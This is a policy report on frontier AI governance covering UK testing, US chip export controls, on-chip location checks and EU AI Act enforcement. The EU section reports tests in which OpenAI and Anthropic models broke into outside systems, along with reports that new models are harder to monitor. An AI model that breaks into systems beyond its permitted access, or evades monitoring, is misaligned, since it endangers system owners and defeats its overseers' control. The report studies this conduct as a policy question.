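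The institute's open-source testing framework, Inspect, is used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators, including some in the US. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Governments that use the same tools can compare their results on the same model, which an international agreement would probably require. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify. That would partly answer Desai's complaint that nobody has settled who is qualified to audit a frontier model. It would also take the institute beyond its present research role, and the same 100 or so specialists would have to do the extra work.

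Ministers also get warnings from people who have tested the models. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The AI Security Institute (2026) had written directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 29, and his office published the letter the next day. Few research bodies have that kind of access, but it helps only if the prime minister is willing to act, and no statute would let him halt a model.

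### Spending to speed AI up

One objection is that governments pay far more to advance AI than to make it safe. Britain's national research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. This is nearly seven times the £240 million that the institute received for the same period. If the October money also falls within that period, UKRI's commitment is still more than four times the institute's total.

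The ratio is better evidence of the government's priorities than of how fast superintelligence will arrive. UKRI backs projects such as a system that detects railway faults and a brain atlas for trials of Alzheimer's treatments, neither of which does much to help a frontier developer. Some of the spending also supports both safety research and AI development. The institute has priority access to public computing programs worth more than £1.5 billion, which a critic could fairly count as money for speeding up AI. But Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes most of the roughly £600 million October package as defense against health and security threats from AI.

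The objection is stronger in the United States and China, where public support for chips, energy and data centers can reach frontier AI companies. Even there, moving all of that support to safety research would not reduce the developers' private funding. More public money could pay for better tests at the British institute and more people to run them, but it would not have bought the institute 17 days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

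## Controls on AI chips: US export rules since 2022

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and a company that knowingly ships them without one can face criminal charges. These controls don't depend on a company's consent, whereas Britain's institute needs a developer's consent before it can test a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, can put a new rule into force within days. But the rules restrict foreign buyers and leave American frontier developers free to use as many chips as they can afford, so they have more effect on which country reaches superintelligence first than on when it arrives.

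### Why chips are easier to control than code

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* points out that officials can count chips, which, unlike code and ideas, can't be copied at almost no cost or sent across borders in seconds. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to chips made in Taiwan by covering goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

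Data centers are also hard to hide. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts a leading American training run at about 100,000 chips, citing xAI's cluster in Memphis. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. CSIS expected clusters to grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, and a single frontier model to need millions by 2030.

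At the frontier, these numbers favor Scherer's view that AI can be regulated because large firms develop it, over McGinnis's picture of research in a garage. The best evidence for McGinnis is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $5.6 million, which a college could pay. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, warns that this figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek needed to work out what to run. So a small group may be able to repeat what others have already worked out, but it can't reach the frontier that way.

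### Two thresholds and two redesigns

A chip control has to define which chips it covers. The first rule, of October 7, 2022, used two tests, and a chip needed a license only if it met both. One was raw calculating power, in a unit that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The other test was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and the limit was 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because training spreads one model over thousands of chips. BIS's default was to refuse licenses to export to China.

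Nvidia kept its chips' computing power but reduced the speed of the connections between them. About a month after the rule, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023. Allen describes it as a degraded version of the H100 that Nvidia developed specifically to comply. The H800 had more than three times the computing power set as the rule's threshold, and DeepSeek used it to train V3.

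The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it released on October 17 and which took effect a month later. The rule dropped the connection test. It covered any data center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as weaker chips with high performance for their area, so that designers could not avoid the controls by dividing one large chip into several small ones. A lower tier covered many chips with a TPP of at least 2,400. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

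Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. It was slow at training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running models that had already been trained. Running models matters more now than it did in 2023, because developers use this kind of computing for AI agents and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, three Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s by 2025 for over $16 billion. The institute calculated that delivering them would more than double China's stock.

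### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control chips worldwide. The rule sorted countries into tiers and also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced days before that deadline that it would not enforce the rule.

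The new administration also changed its policy on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a license. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than six times the H20's. Pensalwar (2026) recounts in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* that this overturned a presumption of denial in force since 2022, and that the government's share rose to 25%.

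In January 2026, BIS wrote the change into a rule under which it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP of up to 21,000. Among other conditions, the Federal Register text limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what its maker sells for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. The concession was still large. The Institute for Progress estimated that with chips of this generation, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50% extra cost, which the Chinese government would probably help pay.

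When the administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it left exporters unsure whether they still needed a license to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that they did. The requirement dates to November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), so the guidance restated an existing duty that some exporters may have believed was gone.

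Chinese developers could still rent chips in data centers they did not own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against this in November 2026, days after a scandal at Nvidia. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), the scandal had raised concern about Chinese firms renting computing power in Southeast Asia. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence" in the administration's broad sense and credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

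Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total TPP of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, under 1% of the Memphis cluster. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large order among them. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

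### Three days for a rule

The intervals between these steps show how fast the tool is, and what slows it down.

| Step | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Nvidia offers the A800, designed around the October 2022 rule | About 1 month |
| BIS issues a rule covering the A800 and H800 | 12 months, and 1 more to take effect |
| The government requires a license for the H20 | About 17 months after the 2023 rule took effect |
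| The government agrees to grant those licenses | 3 months |
| The government abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | 4 months after issue |
| BIS clears up the resulting doubt about Chinese subsidiaries | About 12 months |
| BIS turns the H200 announcement into a rule | About 5 weeks |
| The remote-access rule takes effect | 3 days after filing |

BIS can act within days because Congress has already given it the power. It issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and collects comments afterwards. The comment period for the remote-access rule ends on January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. A letter to a single company is even faster. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that an export-control order suspended access to an American model, Claude Fable 5, from soon after its launch on June 9, 2026 until July 1.

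Yet US officials repeatedly took a year or more to close a known gap in the rules. Drafting took up little of that time. Officials also had to notice the new chip, agree that it mattered, and overcome objections from Nvidia, which stood to lose billions. Nvidia's engineers needed only a few weeks to adapt a product.

Congress has been slower. The House of Representatives first passed a bill on remote access in September 2024, but American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* still listed the Remote Access Security Act as pending in 2026, along with other export bills: the MATCH, Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH Acts. BIS put its own remote-access controls into force more than two years after the first House vote.

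An agency rule, like Biden's executive order, is easy to undo. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as facing a choice between trading the controls for concessions from China and enforcing them firmly. The government's 25% share of chip sales gives it a financial reason to approve them. A statute would stop a president from making such bargains alone, but BIS then couldn't adjust the limits within weeks when a company designs its next chip around them.

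### How far behind is China?

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research group Forethought. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates roughly seven times. The gap in production is larger. David Feith, in a 2026 analysis for the Hudson Institute, puts that year's output at 6.89 million chips on the American side, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, China's leading maker, a ratio of at least 43 to one.

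The two ratios differ so much largely because most of China's compute still comes from American-designed chips. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI study, that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia. Some of these chips arrived before the rules, and others, like the H800 and H20, were legal when sold. Smugglers supplied more. Pensalwar estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that his company broke no trade laws. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, $10 billion would buy 250,000 to 330,000 chips, more than twice as many as the Memphis cluster has. The estimate comes from a commentary that argues for tougher policy, but even half as many chips would be a serious leak. EconoTimes' *U.S.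 Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are now asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in compute. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Cain, independent evaluators placed it third on a leading index, behind two American systems.

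Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by the Institute for Progress, said money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." That is decent evidence that the rules hurt, since his company is the target of the policy. A ban on shipments takes one to two years to show up in models, because a developer needs perhaps six to 12 months to buy and install chips and another six to 18 to build a model with them. A ban that started in late 2026 would affect models in late 2027 at the earliest. Ending a rental contract works much sooner, since the customer loses the compute the day the operator cuts it off.

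This delay is one reason why views on export controls depend on when people expect transformative AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* considers whether it will arrive within two or three years or take a decade or more, since a slower pace gives China time to build its own chip industry. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued in February 2026 that scaling up models looked less promising and that controls on the best chips therefore made less sense than before. OpenAI's sharp gains in pretraining since then have weakened the claim about scaling. The argument still holds if superintelligence is far off, so a reader who expects it in the 2040s has good reason to worry that the rules are pushing China to learn to do without Nvidia.

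### Copying through the front door

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This training still requires chips, but the developer can skip many of the experiments and much of the reinforcement learning that produced the stronger model.

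On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

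The second account seems more plausible, because Chinese laboratories have published original methods that imitation can't explain. But the American complaint shows a limit of chip controls. A license requirement for hardware doesn't stop a customer from using a model through an ordinary account under a false name, and only the company selling access can find that customer. In an essay on 2028, Anthropic asks for both tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and warns that China will otherwise catch up. Anthropic sells some of the models in question, so it would gain commercially from both measures.

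### Can the US slow down and keep its lead?

Avi Parrack argues for Forethought that the United States may have room to slow down if its lead consists mainly of chips. He uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping research compute, while companies continue to deploy AI as widely as they like.

He first argues that hurrying causes its own delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little or nothing. Slowing down would also give laboratories time to protect themselves from spies, which matters because a lead of a few months is worth very little if China can take it overnight by stealing the weights.

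Then comes the arithmetic. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. The gain is smaller than the input because researchers can run only some of their experiments side by side. His two figures fit a simple relation in which speed grows with the square root of compute:

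√3.5 ≈ 1.9.

Under this relation, an American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 29% of its own compute (1/3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and paying customers. The United States would have an even larger advantage in deployment. If China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5.

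One of three objections Parrack raises to his own case is that China might pool its chips while American companies cannot. CSIS considers this the central issue, since the outcome depends on whether one Chinese laboratory can get enough compute, regardless of national totals. Suppose five American laboratories share nine units of compute equally and one Chinese laboratory receives China's entire one unit. Each American laboratory then has 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese one and works about 1.3 times as fast. If an American laboratory gives up half of its research compute, it becomes slightly slower than the Chinese one. Full pooling is unlikely because it would leave China's other AI companies and their customers with no compute, but partial pooling could remove much of the American advantage.

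He also worries that export controls could fail while the US is slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the ratio of American to Chinese computing power fell from nine to three, and the ratio between their laboratories fell in proportion, American research would be only 8% faster, leaving the US almost no lead to give up. Anyone who wants the US to rely on its chip advantage to slow its companies should therefore want the chip rules set in statute.

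The remaining objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident, for example if a Chinese laboratory found a better method and kept it secret. Pacing leaves the chips in place, so a company that saw the danger could move them from customers back to research within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. The strength of that argument depends on how heavily China relies on American models, and Reuters's sources dispute that reliance. Parrack's case looks sound for a moderate slowdown that somebody is watching closely. It is much weaker for a long halt, because a rival with a ninth of the compute would still catch up during that time.

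### Limits built into the chip

An export license controls a chip only until it ships. Some researchers and legislators want to build limits into the hardware to control it afterwards. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment expressing doubt that export controls alone can hold China back.

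One way to check a location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds puts the chip within

d = c × t / 2,

where c is about 300,000 kilometers a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip had not gone to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers distant. A late reply proves nothing, since the network may have been slow, and a smuggler can simply unplug the chip from the internet.

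Keep the Future Human describes stronger features that would make unplugging useless. A metered chip would perform only a licensed amount of work, then stop until it received new permission. A list of approved partners built into the hardware would prevent a chip from joining an unauthorized cluster, which would limit the size of the training runs it could take part in. Attested training would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used to make a model, and treaty inspectors could also use this proof. According to the essay, current chips already have the hardware for a first version, which would work much like the feature that makes a stolen phone useless to the thief.

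An AI chip is harder to protect from tampering than a phone because its owner may be a state with a good laboratory and years of physical access. Buyers may also refuse chips with a foreign off switch. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building them in, but such suspicions help its Chinese competitor Huawei. The millions of chips already in use will become less of a problem as new ones are sold. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, chips sold over the next two years will make up three quarters of the stock at the end of that period. But two years from December 2026 is later than most of the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

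### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms weaken every limit on hardware. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese companies have responded to the chip shortage with engineering, and Kyle Chan gave examples in testimony to Congress in April 2026. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai has adopted, compares each token with selected earlier tokens rather than all of them, as the original design did. Moonshot has a design that handles a million tokens with much less computing and memory. The controls gave these companies a strong reason to look for such methods, and anyone can use the ones they publish.

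If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, even if chips did not improve. An ordinary commercial building can hold 1,200 chips. Keep the Future Human proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the compute that goes into a model, but acknowledges that governments may have to lower it as algorithms improve, or that compute could become largely irrelevant as a measure. Each time the limit is lowered, the rule would cover more companies, and eventually universities.

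Training methods that need fewer chips weaken export controls less than they weaken a fixed cap, because export controls aim to preserve a ratio between countries' chip supplies. If two countries adopt the same method, the one with nine times the chips can still run nine times as many experiments. That advantage matters less when the danger lies in a particular capability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, because once 1,200 chips are enough for that, it makes little difference how many the United States has.

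## A comprehensive statute and its delays: the EU AI Act

Five years and three months passed between the first draft of the European Union's AI Act and the point when a regulator could fine a frontier developer under it. The US Commerce Department put its rule on remote access to chips into force in three days, but it used a power Congress had already granted. The EU had to create the duties, the regulator and the penalties together. The European Commission proposes a law, and then the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, have to agree on a single text.

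| Date | Step | A leading model of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| December 6, 2022 | The Council adds general-purpose AI to its version | GPT-3.5, in the week-old ChatGPT |
| June 14, 2023 | Parliament adds duties for the models behind chatbots | GPT-4 |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text with a 10^25 FLOP threshold | GPT-4 Turbo |
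| May 21, 2024 | The Council gives final approval | GPT-4o |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans begin, for example on social scoring | OpenAI's o1 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI's o3 |
| July 27, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties | Claude Fable 5 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | Claude Fable 5 |
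| December 2, 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems begin | Unknown |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products begin | Unknown |

Rankings differ, and developers often had stronger models in-house, so the last column is only a rough guide. GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph. Winter and Bullock mention that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software.

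### The chapter that came late

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for. Software that ranked job applicants or assessed borrowers counted as high-risk, and its makers would have to test and document it. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which could do both of those jobs and many others. The Council began to fill this gap in its text of December 2022, and Parliament went further six months later. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. The negotiators kept the chapter and finished it within weeks.

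The duties for general-purpose models then moved faster than the rest of the law, going from Parliament's text to full enforcement in a little over three years. The high-risk duties, which were in the first draft, will have taken more than six and a half years if nobody postpones them again. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. National governments were late too. Only eight member states had named their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

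The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, passed quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it came into force eight months later, six days before the deadline it postponed. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into such images from X's Grok tool in January. The EU can therefore respond to a scandal with a binding rule in eleven months, at least when the harm is obvious and a suitable bill is already in progress.

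### The 10^25 FLOP threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

because each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token the model learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used only part of its network for each token and stayed at about a third of it.

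A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

Lawmakers like compute as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. However, compute keeps getting cheaper. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 of them, the size of xAI's Memphis cluster, pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about three days. Ordinary models will soon exceed a threshold that was meant for a handful of exceptional ones.

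Winter and Bullock use California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, to show the risk of a legislature fixing such a number itself. The bill would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had a leading model built on V3, whose final training run cost far less than that, and updating the figure would have required a new bill. The EU partly avoided this problem, since the Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation. But Winter and Bullock point out that other definitions are fixed in the Act. It regulates models, not the companies that make them, so officials have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. That is awkward because frontier developers now update their models every few weeks.

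### Four months of enforcement

A developer whose model is above the threshold must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with an annual turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

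For the first year, the European Commission's AI Office could not use any of these powers and talked to developers instead. It still prefers to do this. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls such conversations a "first tool of choice" and says that in one important way "nothing changes in August".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents developers in the EU, had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. By September, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during tests, and a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's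 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, the Commission sent further questions about the number of incidents, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" so far. Four months after getting its powers, the Commission had not fined any frontier developer or restricted any model.

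A small staff is part of the reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third the size of the technical staff at Britain's institute. Pour Demain, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict enforcement, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030, which looks late given the forecasts for 2027.

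### Brake or filing cabinet?

Most of these duties require developers to document their work but don't slow it down. A developer needs no permission to start a training run, and the Act sets no limit on compute or on the share of research that AI may do. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption may cover the tests in which the models broke out. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the Commission may instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

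The exemption matters even more for automated AI research. Under one of the Act's introductory recitals, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether improving the next model is "essential" to a product. A developer that kept its best system in-house to build a successor would have at least a plausible case that the Act did not apply.

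The closest thing to a rule for halting development is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most of the relevant developers have signed to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risk acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable". In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

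A recall would put real pressure on a developer, which would lose a market of about 450 million people. But the company could still keep the model's weights in an American data center and use them there. There is no public evidence that the Act has delayed a frontier training run. So far, the Act has contributed to safety by letting the Commission demand information it could not demand before, and perhaps by leading developers to take some precautions because they expected to have to explain themselves.

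### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is still easy to steer, people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The Act ran into both halves of the dilemma. In 2021 its drafters could not have known that one kind of model would soon matter more than all the uses on their list. By November 2023 they knew, but three of the EU's largest member states had national companies to defend. Legal scholars call the general lag of law behind technology the "pacing problem", a different sense of "pacing" from deliberately slowing AI down.

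Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible and decisions easy to reverse, so that society could learn from small mistakes. This is good advice when mistakes stay small, but it is less useful if a system could become impossible to correct after one bad decision, as people who worry about superintelligence expect.

### Koonin: no jurisdiction can do it alone

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that legislation can solve the problem. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules on the use of AI feasible, but argues that rules on developing more capable AI cannot limit what capabilities exist in any jurisdiction, for three reasons. Inspectors have little to look for, because training leaves no distinctive trace and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. States break agreements that weaken them. And a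 government that restrains AI deprives oncologists and farmers of its benefits, as well as weapons designers.

He wants governments to require developers to keep records that officials can inspect in confidence. He also wants defenses against misuse, public money for research into how models work, and narrow international agreements on matters such as AI-assisted bioweapons. He wants the United States to stay ahead because someone will lead, and he would prefer a country with courts and a free press.

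The Act supports part of this argument. It has not limited what any model can do, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that a developer has already posted online for free. But its rules on frontier developers have been more feasible to put into effect than its rules on use. The rules on use were delayed to 2027 and 2028, while the rules on frontier developers came into force on schedule and the AI Office used its new powers within three weeks. This is probably because the high-risk rules need thousands of firms and 27 national governments to get ready, whereas one office in Brussels can write to a small group of developers.

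Koonin also warns that a laboratory could move abroad if supervision became intolerable. The Act applies to anyone who sells in Europe, wherever they are based, so moving would help only if the company also gave up its European customers. His example of undetectable training is a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the Act's threshold and far below the frontier. He is probably right that nobody can stop such models, but frontier training still needs data centers that draw as much power as a town.

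### Ball: wait until the problem takes shape

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90% but still opposes most early regulation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he argued that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early choice narrows the later ones. For example, a legislature might guard against rogue AI when the real danger was a company with too much power, and its rules might harm the open models that could have kept that company in check. He expects compute thresholds to work less well over time and would rather regulate companies than models.

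The Act partly bears him out. It began as a product safety law, with duties that apply once a product goes on the market. That made sense for hiring software, but lawmakers kept the same approach when they added frontier models, so the law is weakest on what happens inside the developer's company. The postponement of the high-risk duties also suggests that Europe wrote detailed rules long before anyone knew how to comply with them. But the early draft gave lawmakers a bill they could amend when ChatGPT appeared, so they didn't have to start from nothing in 2023.

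The Act's timeline also lets us estimate how much waiting would delay enforcement. If the EU had waited until December 2026 to draft its chapter on general-purpose models, and had then moved at the same speed, enforcement would begin around February 2030. That would be no great loss if superintelligence is 15 years away, but far too late on the AI Futures Project's dates. Ball, who argues for waiting, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but backed its successor a year later, after reasoning models had impressed him, so by his own standard part of the problem had taken shape by 2025.

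### Winter and Bullock: build the capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare now and decide later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". A government would protect whistleblowers, pay for evaluations, hire more experts than it currently needs and require developers to report on their models. It would not impose strict rules until the need was clear. They argue that such preparation takes years but hardly burdens companies. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five developers to each send the government an email every few months. The strategy is radical in its budget, which they think should be almost unlimited because even a small chance of improving a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify the cost.

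They distrust detailed rules written in advance. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the US Congress passed to govern home taping. The personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete.

Their strategy fits the Act's record best. The general-purpose chapter worked much as they would want. After a year of reports and conversations, the office gained powers it could hold in reserve, and it began asking questions within weeks of those powers taking effect. But Europe skipped the hiring. Winter and Bullock blame low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities. With 36 evaluators, the office has the legal authority to inspect a frontier model but may not have enough people to inspect several at once.

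The plan is less convincing about when to act. Officials have to declare that preparation is over, and they may hesitate or disagree while AI keeps improving. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them, but this makes a fast response harder. They do suggest rules that take effect only when a set event occurs, such as a model passing a test for dangerous capabilities. The EU has no such trigger for restricting a model, so the Commission must decide case by case. In early December 2026, it was still reading the companies' replies about break-ins from the summer.

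## Slowing research by law: California's SB 53, AB 1 and SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of its compute that a frontier developer may use to make AI more capable. The EU's AI Act has no such limit. A companion bill, AB 1, would put state-assigned evaluators inside the companies. Both bills go well beyond California's first step, SB 53, a 2025 law that mainly requires developers to publish documents and report accidents.

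### A year of disclosure

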